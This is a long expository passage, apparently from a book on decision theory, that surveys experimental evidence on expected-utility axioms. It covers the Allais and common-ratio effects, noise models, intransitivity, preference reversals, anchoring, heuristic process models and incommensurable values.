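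Most writers take the usual answers to Allais's questions as a violation of independence, but *On rereading Savage* (2021) argues that they can also be explained as a violation of Savage's continuity axiom. Roughly, this axiom requires that a change confined to a sufficiently unlikely event not reverse a strict preference. People who choose A will not accept one losing ticket in a hundred, even if ten of the others pay 500 million. But the questions do not show whether they would accept one losing ticket in a million, so independence is easier to test than continuity with these questions.

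In early experiments, psychologists asked students Allais's questions with dollars in place of francs, and nobody received any money. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the effect "a fragile empirical finding". A manuscript version of the paper lists results from 83 experiments, with 9,152 pairs of answers. The table shows results from five of these experiments, by John Conlisk, Huck and Müller, and Baillon and colleagues, with prizes in 2010 dollars.

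| Experiment | Top prize | Consistent (A and C, or B and D) | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, simple lotteries | $8.8 million, imaginary | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| Conlisk, lotteries in three steps | $8.8 million, imaginary | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Huck and Müller, students | $5.7 million, imaginary | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| Huck and Müller, students | $28, real | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Baillon and colleagues | $23, real | 41% | 3% | 56% |

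People who answered at random would be consistent half the time, so the 50% consistency in Conlisk's simple version is not evidence for expected utility. Random answers would also produce as many people who chose A and D as people who chose B and C, but Conlisk found more than six times as many who chose A and D. By contrast, almost all of Huck and Müller's students satisfied independence when they were playing for $28.

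Choosing A and D violates independence, and so does choosing B and C. The design of the questions affects which pair is more common. Switching from A to B replaces an 11% chance of the middle prize with a 10% chance of the top prize and a 1% chance of nothing. When experimenters split the probability taken from the middle prize about evenly between the top prize and nothing, as Baillon and colleagues did, subjects tend to choose B and C instead of A and D. Across all the experiments with imaginary money, A and D was about three times as common as B and C, but with real money B and C was slightly more common.

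Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that presenting the options as simple lotteries, instead of in stages or as frequencies, makes the answers A and D more likely by 13.5 percentage points. Imaginary stakes add an estimated 9.8 points, but this effect is no longer statistically significant once they allow for similarities among experiments by the same team. Experimenters rarely have millions of dollars to give away, so the largest prizes were nearly always imaginary, and we can't learn from this work how people would choose between real fortunes.

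Conlisk's two versions gave subjects the same overall chances of the same prizes, so any utility function for money would imply the same choices in both. Yet the proportion of consistent subjects rose from 50% to 72% when he described the lotteries in steps. Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest that the steps make the problem easier to think about. If so, some of the people who answered A and D did so because they failed to notice that the two questions were alike, not because they particularly valued certainty.

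### The common-ratio effect and noise

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported a simpler violation in 1979. Most of their subjects (80%) chose 3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000, but most (65%) also chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. If we set u(0) = 0, preferring the certain 3,000 means that u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 u(3,000) > 0.2 u(4,000), so the same person should take the 25% chance of 3,000. This is called the common-ratio effect because the ratio between the two chances is the same in both choices.

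Part of this shift could be noise, since people often choose differently when they meet the same pair of gambles twice. Suppose that the probability of taking the safer option is

P(safer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the expected utility of the safer option minus that of the riskier one, measured on a scale set by the amount of noise. An 80% chance of choosing the safer option requires d = ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing the chances of winning by four also divides d by four, to about 0.35, and P(safer) drops to about 59%. The options are now closer in value, so mistakes are more common. The proportion of riskier choices has risen from 20% to 41% although nobody's preferences violate independence. The economist Graham Loomes made this point in 2005.

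But d stays positive however small it gets, so P(safer) can't fall below a half. In Kahneman and Tversky's second question it was 35%. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) therefore proposes counting a violation only when the majority switches sides. It proves that, under a wide range of assumptions about noise, this test does not wrongly reject expected utility. It applies the test to 143 common-ratio experiments that Blavatskyy's team surveyed in 2023. The majority switched from the safer to the riskier option in 41% of them, and in the opposite direction in 7%. By the measure many researchers use, which counts any drop in the proportion of safer choices, 79% of the experiments showed the effect.

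Noise can explain more if people differ in what they want and make more mistakes on one question than on the other. Suppose 70 people out of 100 prefer the safer option in both questions, and 30 prefer the riskier one in both. On the first question, the 70 all choose the safer option and 10 of the 30 choose it by mistake, giving 80 safer choices. On the second, 35 of the 70 choose the riskier option by mistake and the 30 make no mistakes, giving 35 safer choices. These are Kahneman and Tversky's percentages, yet nobody's underlying preferences violate independence.

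If we allow any errors that leave each person choosing what they prefer at least half the time, most published results on the common-ratio effect fit expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that such a lenient test would hardly ever detect a violation. They simulated 10,000 experiments on people who follow prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility. In that theory, people overweight small probabilities, underweight large ones, and give losses more weight than gains. The lenient test rejected expected utility in 3 of the experiments, while the majority test rejected it in 9,727.

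McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to separate noise from preference by asking people for amounts instead of choices. With Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, participants would state what certain sum is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and what sum, if they had a 25% chance of getting it, is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. By independence, the two sums should be equal. If errors are equally likely to make either sum the larger one, noise alone won't create a consistent gap between them. In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference.

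Averages of such answers can mislead, however, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid show. If a woman's utility is the square root of her winnings, an 80% chance of 4,000 has an expected utility of 0.8 × √4,000, or about 50.6. Without errors, she would name about 2,560 in both questions. But suppose she is equally likely to overvalue or undervalue the gamble by 3 units of utility. In the question about certain money, her answers are about 53.6² and 47.6², which average 2,569. In the question with a 25% chance, she has to divide by 0.25 to work back to a sum of money, which makes the error four times as large. Her answers are then about 62.6² and 38.6², which average 2,704. Her averages therefore seem to show a common-ratio effect, although she satisfies every axiom.

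This error could not explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found no effect, because it would have produced an apparent one. But larger errors in the question about certain money could hide a real effect in the same way. McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledge the problem with averages, and they also counted how often each answer was the larger one. That count is safer, but some kinds of correlation between a person's errors on the two questions can still distort it.

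The teams do agree that the effect depends on the prizes and probabilities. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the majority test to choices that McGranaghan and colleagues had collected over a wider range of problems, they found the effect in 10% of cases and its reverse in another 10%. They also simulated one chooser who follows prospect theory, facing 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities, and the preference reversed in only 383. In all of those, the certain sum was within 20% of the gamble's expected value, as in Kahneman and Tversky's problem, which offered a certain 3,000 or a gamble with an expected value of 3,200. The low rate in the wider range of problems is therefore compatible with a real violation of independence, but it also means that people may make many ordinary choices without showing it.

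In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), McGranaghan and colleagues studied common-ratio problems together with problems like Allais's. They report patterns that contradict the leading alternatives to expected utility, and propose a new model based on "upside potential". Their earlier null result is therefore no reason to think people satisfy independence in general.

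One can also save independence by describing the outcomes differently. Someone who gambles on an 80% chance of 4,000 and loses knows that they could have had 3,000. Someone who loses a gamble with a 20% chance would probably have got nothing from the other option either. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves that the usual answers fit independence if an outcome includes what the other option would have paid. The traveller similarly claimed that staying at home is a different outcome when the alternative is mountaineering. Regret is at least reasonable to care about, but a psychologist who had decided beforehand to count only money would still record a violation.

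### Circles that may not be circles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky looked for violations of transitivity using five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance of winning by one twenty-fourth and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. He drew the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but to notice the difference in chances between the first and last gambles and choose the better chance. They would then prefer each gamble to the next but the last to the first, which violates transitivity.

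Tversky tested eighteen students and selected eight who showed signs of choosing in circles. He then offered them each pair of gambles twenty times over several weeks, and most of the eight usually chose as he had predicted. Because he had selected them for this tendency, the result shows that some people choose in circles, but not how many do.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, questioned whether even these students had circular preferences. Suppose a man's taste in music changes from day to day. On a third of days he ranks Bach first, Mozart second and Chopin third. On another third his order is Mozart, Chopin, Bach, and on the rest it is Chopin, Bach, Mozart. He therefore prefers Bach to Mozart, Mozart to Chopin, and Chopin to Bach, each on two days in three. As in Condorcet's paradox, with days in place of voters, his usual choices form a circle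 although his ranking on any given day is transitive.

We can test whether changing tastes explain someone's choices, because they cannot produce every pattern. On any one day, at most two of the three preferences "Bach over Mozart", "Mozart over Chopin" and "Chopin over Bach" can hold if the ranking is transitive. The proportions of days on which each preference holds therefore can't add up to more than 2. A person who has each preference on two-thirds of days passes this test, since the total is exactly 2, but a person who has each on 80% of days fails, since the total is 2.4. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober applied conditions like this to Tversky's data and to data from more than twenty other studies of people and animals. They found that transitive rankings that vary were consistent with many of the results other researchers had taken as evidence of circular preferences.

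Their standard is lenient. It lets a person have any mixture of rankings, and someone with truly circular preferences could meet it if they also chose erratically. But the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that people's preferences are circular, and so far the evidence for transitivity is much better than the evidence for independence. A person who satisfies transitivity may still need more than one utility function. The man with changing tastes satisfies it every day, but over a month he would need at least three.

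### Choosing from budgets

A person can also avoid circles in three or four laboratory gambles and still choose inconsistently over a longer series. Economists test for this with budgets. If someone buys one combination of goods when they could have afforded another, economists say they have revealed a preference for the one they bought. A utility function that always favours having more can fit the choices from a series of budgets if and only if these revealed preferences contain no circles.

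In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) report a large experiment of this kind. Each subject made 25 decisions about how to divide tokens between a blue account and a red account. A computer drew the budget for each decision at random, so tokens of one colour were sometimes much cheaper than those of the other. Only one account paid out, and each was equally likely to be the one, so a subject could gamble on the cheaper colour or play safe by buying some of both.

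Suppose a man is twice given 100 points to spend on blue and red tokens. When blue tokens cost 1 point each and red tokens 2, he buys 20 blue and 40 red. When blue tokens cost 2 and red tokens 1, he buys 40 blue and 20 red. Each time, he could have bought the other combination for 80 points and had 20 left over. He has therefore chosen each combination over the other when the other was cheaper, so no such utility function fits his choices.

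A standard measure of how serious this is, devised by the economist Sydney Afriat, is how far all the budgets would have to shrink before the circles disappeared. If each budget were worth only 80 points, the man could no longer have afforded more than he turned down, and his choices would not contradict each other. His efficiency index is therefore 0.8. Someone with no circles scores 1. Because a single careless click can create a circle, it is useful that the index distinguishes people who waste a fraction of one per cent of their budget from people who waste a fifth.

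Choi and colleagues found that consistency scores varied greatly, both between social groups and within them. In a 2011 version of the work, they reported lower consistency among people with low incomes, people with less education, women and older people. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth, and this figure changed little when they controlled for income, education, family structure, risk tolerance and personality.

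The link with education and wealth suggests that consistency is partly a skill. People who find it harder to compare 25 budgets would make more contradictory choices even if their wants were as orderly as anyone else's. But this is a correlation, and poverty or distraction could also reduce people's consistency. A high score also doesn't show that someone chose well. A man who put everything into the blue account every time, even when red tokens were cheaper and just as likely to pay, would have a perfect score. The test doesn't require independence either, since it checks only whether some utility function over combinations of tokens fits the choices, so a subject could score 1 and still give the usual answers to Allais.

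### Risk without the risk

If inconsistency comes partly from difficulty, people should make similar mistakes when a problem is equally complicated but involves no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this with sets of 100 boxes. In one task, 90 boxes contain $25 each and 10 are empty. The lottery pays the contents of one box opened at random, which gives a 90% chance of $25. Oprea also offered a "mirror" of the lottery, which pays the average of all 100 boxes. That is $22.50 for certain, so anyone who values the mirror differently has made a mistake.

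The 184 people in Oprea's main experiment valued a series of lotteries and their mirrors by choosing between each one and a list of rising sums of money. With the lotteries, he found the usual results. People valued a 10% chance of $25 at more than its average payout and a 90% chance at less. When the $25 was a loss, they treated a small chance of losing it as worse than it was and a large chance as less bad. They also demanded unusually good odds to accept a gamble that mixed gains with losses. A utility function with bends in the right places could produce the valuations of gains, so these results need not violate an axiom. But prospect theory explains them by the same distortion of probabilities as the common-ratio effect.

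People made nearly the same mistakes with the mirrors as with the lotteries. Oprea estimates that the distortion of small and large chances was 97% as strong with mirrors, and the aversion to losses 80% as strong. People who erred more on mirrors also valued lotteries further from their average payout, with a correlation of 0.68. He classified 82% of subjects as showing the distortions without risk, and 59% as showing them no more strongly when there was risk. Only 14% showed them with lotteries alone, as they would if the cause were a special attitude to risk. Changing how subjects were asked for their values affected their answers about four times as much as removing the risk.

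Oprea concludes that these patterns are largely mistakes made when something is hard to value. In *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, Wu (2025) announced a reanalysis with Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and Robert Walatka in which they attribute the patterns to a confusing experiment instead. Three-quarters of Oprea's subjects made at least one error on the questions that checked whether they understood the instructions. Those subjects preferred a plainly worse option five to ten times as often as subjects in earlier studies. The remaining quarter mostly valued the mirrors correctly but valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

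Confusion could produce Oprea's results. Someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will name $12.50 on average, which is far above the average payout with ten full boxes ($2.50) and far below the average payout with ninety ($22.50). This person will seem to overweight small chances and underweight large ones without having thought about chances at all. The same people are likely to be careless in both parts of the experiment, so their errors on lotteries and mirrors will also be correlated.

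Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that he had designed the questions to teach the rules, and that subjects made far fewer errors as they received corrections. He also objected to the critics' use of medians. Among subjects who made no errors on these questions, the median valuation of mirrors was about right, but the average was still wrong in the direction prospect theory predicts. Valuations of lotteries and mirrors also remained correlated. About three-quarters of the deviations from the average payout were in the predicted direction.

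That last figure is weak evidence, because random answers would give much the same result. Values spread evenly between $0 and $25 would be too high for ten full boxes nine times out of ten, and too high for twenty-five full boxes three times out of four. In July 2025, four months after Oprea's reply, Wu and his co-authors revised their comment to argue that noise had also produced the correlation. The median is also a good measure of what a typical careful person does, because a few wild answers cannot move it much. So far, Oprea has shown that people can make these errors when no risk is involved, but not that they explain most of what careful people do with lotteries. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that Oprea does not explain how complexity would lead to the particular errors that prospect theory predicts.

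In *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, Oprea denies that he wants to replace prospect theory. He regards it as a description of how people choose, but thinks researchers have never agreed on what it describes. His dispute with the critics is therefore partly about what people want. Someone who values ninety full boxes at $18, whether as a lottery or as a mirror, presumably wants money in the ordinary way and has misjudged what the boxes are worth, so help with the sum would change the answer. Someone who values the mirror at $22.50 and the lottery at $18 has understood the sum and dislikes the risk. If the strength of that dislike changes with the odds in a way that no utility function fits, better arithmetic will not make the person's preferences consistent.

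Mistakes like the woman's are only weak evidence against the axioms-plus-consequences picture, which allows for bad arithmetic. They are stronger evidence against expected utility as a process model, since a brain that reliably weighted each outcome by its probability would not get $18 from ninety boxes. If people violate the axioms of expected utility with full understanding, then no single utility function for money describes what they want, even as an as-if model. But those violations could also come from a few basic wants, such as wanting money and wanting to be safe.

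Economists do not yet have a reliable way to tell which violations are mistakes and which reflect what people really want. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods for identifying mistakes in choices between risky options. One tests for specific misunderstandings, another uses people's reported confidence in their choices, and the third, like Oprea's, checks whether the same pattern appears where it is clearly a mistake. The methods identified different choices as mistakes and led to conflicting conclusions about which attitudes to risk people really hold.

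## Preferences formed at the moment of choice

To call a choice a mistake, one has to assume that the person already had a preference and failed to act on it. Many psychologists doubt that people always have one. They think people form many of their preferences when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind, instead of reading them off a stored scale. If people had a stored scale of value, two ways of asking what they prefer should agree, just as a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer should agree about which of two rooms is warmer.

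### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, compared people's choices with their prices. They gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets like this one:

- The safer bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The riskier bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

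The expected payouts are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. The students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who would rather play the safer bet should ask more for it. Yet 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of the students never made it. Students rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

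Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether random slips could explain the result. Suppose that each student has one true order for a pair of bets but sometimes reverses it by mistake when choosing or pricing. Let p be the probability that the student truly prefers the safer bet. The frequencies of the four possible combinations of choice and price then give p(1 − p) = 0.295. No probability satisfies this, because p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, which it reaches when p is one half. And if p were one half, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common. In fact, students chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%.

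This test is valid only if pricing errors are equally likely to favour either bet, which may not be true. A student who picks a price at random between zero and the top prize will ask $2 on average for the safer bet and $8 for the riskier one, and will price the riskier one higher seven times out of eight. Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment is therefore important, though it had only 14 subjects. They went through all the choices and prices three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round, and then played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. Six still priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one, and another five sometimes did.

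The likely cause is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win, $16 for the riskier bet and $4 for the safer one, and adjusting it downwards too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible loss predicted only which bet people chose, and the size of the prize predicted only the prices they gave. One student said that choosing and pricing gave him "two different perspectives on the problem".

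A student with these preferences is open to a money pump. Suppose he values the riskier bet at $7 and the safer one at $3.90, but would rather play the safer one. The experimenter sells him the riskier bet for $7, lets him swap it for the safer one, and buys that back for $3.90. He has no bet and is $3.10 poorer. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 reversers from the roulette experiment and urged them to be consistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only when they heard about the money pump, and two refused. Unlike someone who gets two different totals from the same column of figures, these students couldn't work out which answer was wrong by checking, and had to decide whether the choice or the price was closer to what they wanted.

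The effect is among the most reliable in decision research. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found it again among the customers of a Las Vegas casino. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* reports a rate above 50% for suitably designed bets. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* (2024) found that the reversals persist when the bets are easier to compare. The effect also occurs without gambling. In *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making* (2024), people chose a smaller reward soon over a larger one later 74% of the time, but put a higher price on the smaller reward only 31% of the time.

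### An arbitrary first price

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reported six experiments on how people arrive at a price. "Coherent" here means that a person's prices are orderly relative to one another, not that the person's wants support one another. In the first experiment, 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and a computer keyboard. They turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then gave the most they would pay, knowing that they might really have to buy one. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Although the students did not know what the keyboard or a cheaper trackball was worth to them, more than 95% valued the keyboard more.

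Most of the other experiments used a high-pitched scream played through headphones. The sound has no market price, and people could hear it before saying what they would accept to hear it again. The researchers asked some of the 132 subjects whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. All then named the lowest payment they would take for sounds of different lengths. Those who had first considered 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds, in almost the same proportions. The gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds, so practice with the sound did not lead people to a settled price.

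A further experiment used sounds lasting up to ten minutes and varied their order.

| Length of sound | Average price when it came first | Average price when it came last |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 600 seconds | $5.16 | $7.15 |

The people who began with the short sound and those who began with the long one started from fairly similar prices. Each group then adjusted sensibly for length, the first raising its prices for longer sounds and the second lowering them for shorter ones, and the two groups ended far apart. When Ariely and colleagues gave people three different numbers in turn, the first number affected the last price more than the third did. In an auction, bids converged within each group of traders, but not between groups that had started from different numbers.

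Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a woman would pay something between $5 and $30 for an average bottle of wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If someone asks whether she would buy the average bottle for $25, she could answer either way. If she says yes, she must then value the rare bottle at more than $25 to be consistent. Anyone who remembers their earlier answers and keeps later ones consistent with them will satisfy transitivity, even if the first answer was arbitrary. So although there is good evidence that people's preferences are transitive, it is only weak evidence that those preferences come from a stored scale.

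People's responses to prices are no better evidence. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that shoppers who chose at random from what they could afford would still, on average, buy less of a good when its price rose. Someone with $100 can buy up to 100 apples at $1 each, and will buy 50 on average if he picks the number at random. At $2 each, the average drops to 25.

The first price is a little like an axiom, since the later prices follow from it. But it isn't a basic want, and a person with a different social security number would have started with a different price. Its consequences are also limited. Raising people's price for the sound did not change how annoying they ranked it beside missing a bus or having a blood test. This suggests that people already have an order of likes and dislikes but make up the rates at which they trade one for another. These rates need not involve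 money. In the last experiment, people chose between listening to the sound and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. To avoid the drink, those who had first considered one minute of the sound would on average endure up to 82 seconds of it, and those who had first considered three minutes would endure up to 162 seconds.

### How well the anchoring result has held up

An early attempt to repeat the study with sounds raised the fear that the original result was a fluke. The blog Data Colada replied that the replication's effect was smaller in cents but similar in relative terms. It also pointed to the original paper's p-values, which give the probability of results at least as extreme if there were no effect. Researchers who publish only their lucky results tend to report p-values just under the usual limit of 0.05, but four of the original paper's five were below 0.01 and the other was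 below 0.02. Uri Simonsohn, one of the blog's writers, repeats the social security experiment with his students every year.

The largest direct challenge is *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020). Its 316 subjects rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price of up to €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then named their lowest selling price. Because they rolled the die themselves, they could see that the first price was random. People who rolled high prices asked for €6.07 on average and people who rolled low prices asked for €5.79, a 5% difference that could easily be due to chance.

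Ioannidis and colleagues then compared 19 studies in which people stood to gain or lose by their answers. In Ariely's experiment with products, people with high numbers gave prices 71% above those of people with low numbers. In similar experiments, Bergman and colleagues (2010) found a difference of 43%, and Alevy and colleagues (2015) found only 6%. Three comparisons by Fudenberg and colleagues, with numbers that were plainly random, found no effect. Across all the studies, the number affected prices only when people could have taken it for information about the good. That may include social security numbers, since about a third of subjects in an earlier experiment thought theirs was informative. Ioannidis and colleagues conclude that arbitrary numbers do not shape people's preferences, but that people are easily misled about what is relevant.

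This explanation works well for wine. A shopper who takes the number as a hint about the price in the shops has good reason to change her offer, because she could buy the bottle there instead. The explanation works less well for the scream, since nobody else knows how much thirty seconds of it bothers you. A person who already had a price for that discomfort wouldn't need a hint. Of the 19 studies, only the one by Fudenberg and colleagues combined a plainly random number with an unfamiliar good. Their subjects valued lotteries rather than an experience like the scream, and the number had no effect. So the claim that any number will move a price is probably false. The effect of the order of the sounds doesn't depend on that claim, and is better evidence that people had no fixed price to report.

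*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by the original authors, goes further and questions whether people can always tell if a familiar activity is pleasant. If they can't, pleasure would be hard to reason from as an axiom, because people would not reliably know what leads to it.

### Two process models on one choice

Two models describe how people could choose between gambles without retrieving a stored value for each one. Both explain why, in Kahneman and Tversky's problem, most people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

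In decision by sampling, a thing's value is its rank among the cases that come to mind. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, give the example of someone who judges their income by recalling two lower incomes and six higher ones. Their income is higher than two of the eight, so its value is 0.25. The person only has to judge which of two incomes is larger, without placing either on a scale.

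Suppose a man facing the gambles recalls eight sums of money (100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 2,500, 3,500, 5,000 and 10,000) and four chances (10%, 30%, 50% and 90%). A prize of 3,000 is larger than five of the eight sums, and a prize of 4,000 is larger than six. If he gives prizes and chances equal weight, the options score as follows.

| Option | Rank of the prize | Rank of the chance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
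| 3,000 for certain | 0.625 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Like most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects, he takes the certain 3,000 in the first choice and the chance of 4,000 in the second. He violates independence because he recalls no chances between 20% and 25%, so the two seem equal to him.

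The priority heuristic, which Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed in 2006, uses no scores. For gambles with no possible losses, it has three steps.

1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, take the gamble with the better one.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of the worst outcome. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, take the gamble where it is less likely.
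3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger prize.

In the first choice, the worst outcomes are 3,000 and nothing, which differ by far more than 400, so the person takes the certain 3,000 without looking at the chances. In the second choice, both worst outcomes are nothing, and their chances, 75% and 80%, are too close to decide the matter. The person then compares the prizes and takes the chance of 4,000.

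The heuristic fails badly elsewhere. A person who followed it would stop at the first step and take $10 for certain over a 99% chance of $100. Its inventors limit it to hard choices, where the gambles have similar expected values, but then people need some other way to recognise an easy choice. It also predicts that everyone will choose in circles among Tversky's five gambles. A person following it would pick the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, whose chances of winning nothing differ by about four percentage points, but the better chance of winning between the first and last, where the difference is about seventeen points. Tversky found this pattern only among students he had selected for it.

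The most direct evidence about the steps people take comes from *Process Models Deserve Process Data* (Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen, 2008), which hid the prizes and probabilities behind boxes on a screen and recorded the order in which people opened them. The heuristic implies that people compare prizes with prizes and probabilities with probabilities across the two gambles. Instead, the subjects often moved between a prize and its probability, as they would if they were combining the two.

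Decision by sampling is harder to refute, because its predictions depend on what a person remembers. Suppose the man had recently seen prices of 3,200, 3,400, 3,600 and 3,800, and these replaced four of the sums between 500 and 3,500 in his memory. Now 3,000 is larger than two of the eight sums, and 4,000 is still larger than six. The certain 3,000 scores 0.63 and the gamble 0.75, so he gambles. Someone using the priority heuristic would take the certain money whatever they had just seen. An experimenter can therefore distinguish between the two models by changing what people see before they choose.

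Some results fit the idea that people judge by comparison. Ariely and colleagues cite an experiment in which people named prices for small and large quantities of goods such as toilet paper and tuna. The difference between the two prices was 2.5 times as large when the same person priced both quantities as when different people did. They also cite a study of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and another who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who saw one candidate at a time rated the first more highly, but people who saw both preferred the second. A number of jobs is hard to judge without another number to compare it with. These results would also fit any model in which people compare amounts, so they do not show that people use ranks alone.

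### Goods without a common scale

Walasek and Brown argue that people use ranks because they often have no common scale. In their example, a university is choosing between two researchers. The first has an h-index (a measure of how often others cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, and the second has scores of 40 and 7. Each is better by one standard, but there is no further standard for deciding whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. Walasek and Brown call a standard that applies in a particular context, such as teaching value, a covering value. People can trade one quality for another under a single covering value. For example, if outgoing and conscientious people both make better teachers, more of one quality can make up for less of the other. But on this view, people cannot trade one covering value for another.

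A person who has only ranks can then contradict himself even if he makes every comparison correctly. The table shows an example from Walasek and Brown, where 1 is the best rank and a lower total is better.

| | Location | Facilities | Lighting | Rent | Parking | Size | Decoration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Apartment 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
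| Apartment 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 15 |

Apartment 1 comes first and Apartment 3 last. If someone else rents Apartment 2, the person has to rank the other two again. Apartment 3 is better on rent, size, decoration and parking, so it now has a total of 10 and Apartment 1 has 11. His preference reverses because an apartment he was not going to take is no longer available. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any method of combining several rankings into one that meets a few modest conditions must have some fault of this sort. Arrow was writing about voters' rankings, but the proof applies equally to one person's standards.

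Walasek and Brown concede that it is hard to prove that no common scale exists, but they argue that many puzzling results would be less surprising without one. For example, if a person switches between job candidates because teaching has come to mind instead of research, the switch needs no further explanation. In a thought experiment, they expect such reversals to disappear when an experimenter tells people which covering value matters.

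They also report more direct evidence, from experiments in which people compared apartments with different rents and distances from the city centre. Besides choosing one or saying they were indifferent, some people could answer "cannot compare". They did so almost 20% of the time, mostly when they would otherwise have said they were indifferent. Unlike forced choices, these responses provide evidence about completeness. They suggest that people have real gaps in their preferences, although some of the answers may only mean that the comparison was too much trouble.

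The psychologist Jonathan Baron has the best reply. He imagines a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection, whose treatment would raise her chance of miscarriage by one in 100,000. She would accept the treatment without hesitation, although her life and her pregnancy are about as different as two values can be. Baron concludes that people can trade such different values against each other, and that the difficulty is practical. Walasek and Brown answer that she might be following a simple rule that ignores one of the values.

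No single rule of that kind seems adequate. If she considered only her own life, she would also accept a treatment that made miscarriage almost certain in order to avoid a tiny risk of death. If she considered only the pregnancy, she would refuse the treatment in Baron's example. She could ignore small risks, but what counts as small would have to depend on how dangerous the infection was, and a rule that adjusts in this way is a trade-off. Still, she may not have an exact rate of exchange. She may be sure about extreme cases and have no preference over a wide range between them, like the engineer who could not weigh her salary against time with her children. The evidence fits rough comparisons like these better than an exact common scale or no comparison at all. Whether the brain has a common currency is a separate question.

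### Predicting choices on a large scale

Most of these experiments used a few dozen problems that researchers had designed to make a point. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*, collected online choices on almost 10,000 pairs of gambles and had computers search for the best version of each theory. One search kept the form of expected utility and looked for the best-fitting utility function, another did the same for prospect theory, and others allowed more freedom. Given enough data, choices were predicted better by models in which a gamble's value depends on the one it is paired with than by models that value each gamble separately. The team's own model switches between two utility functions, and between two ways of weighting probabilities, depending on the problem.

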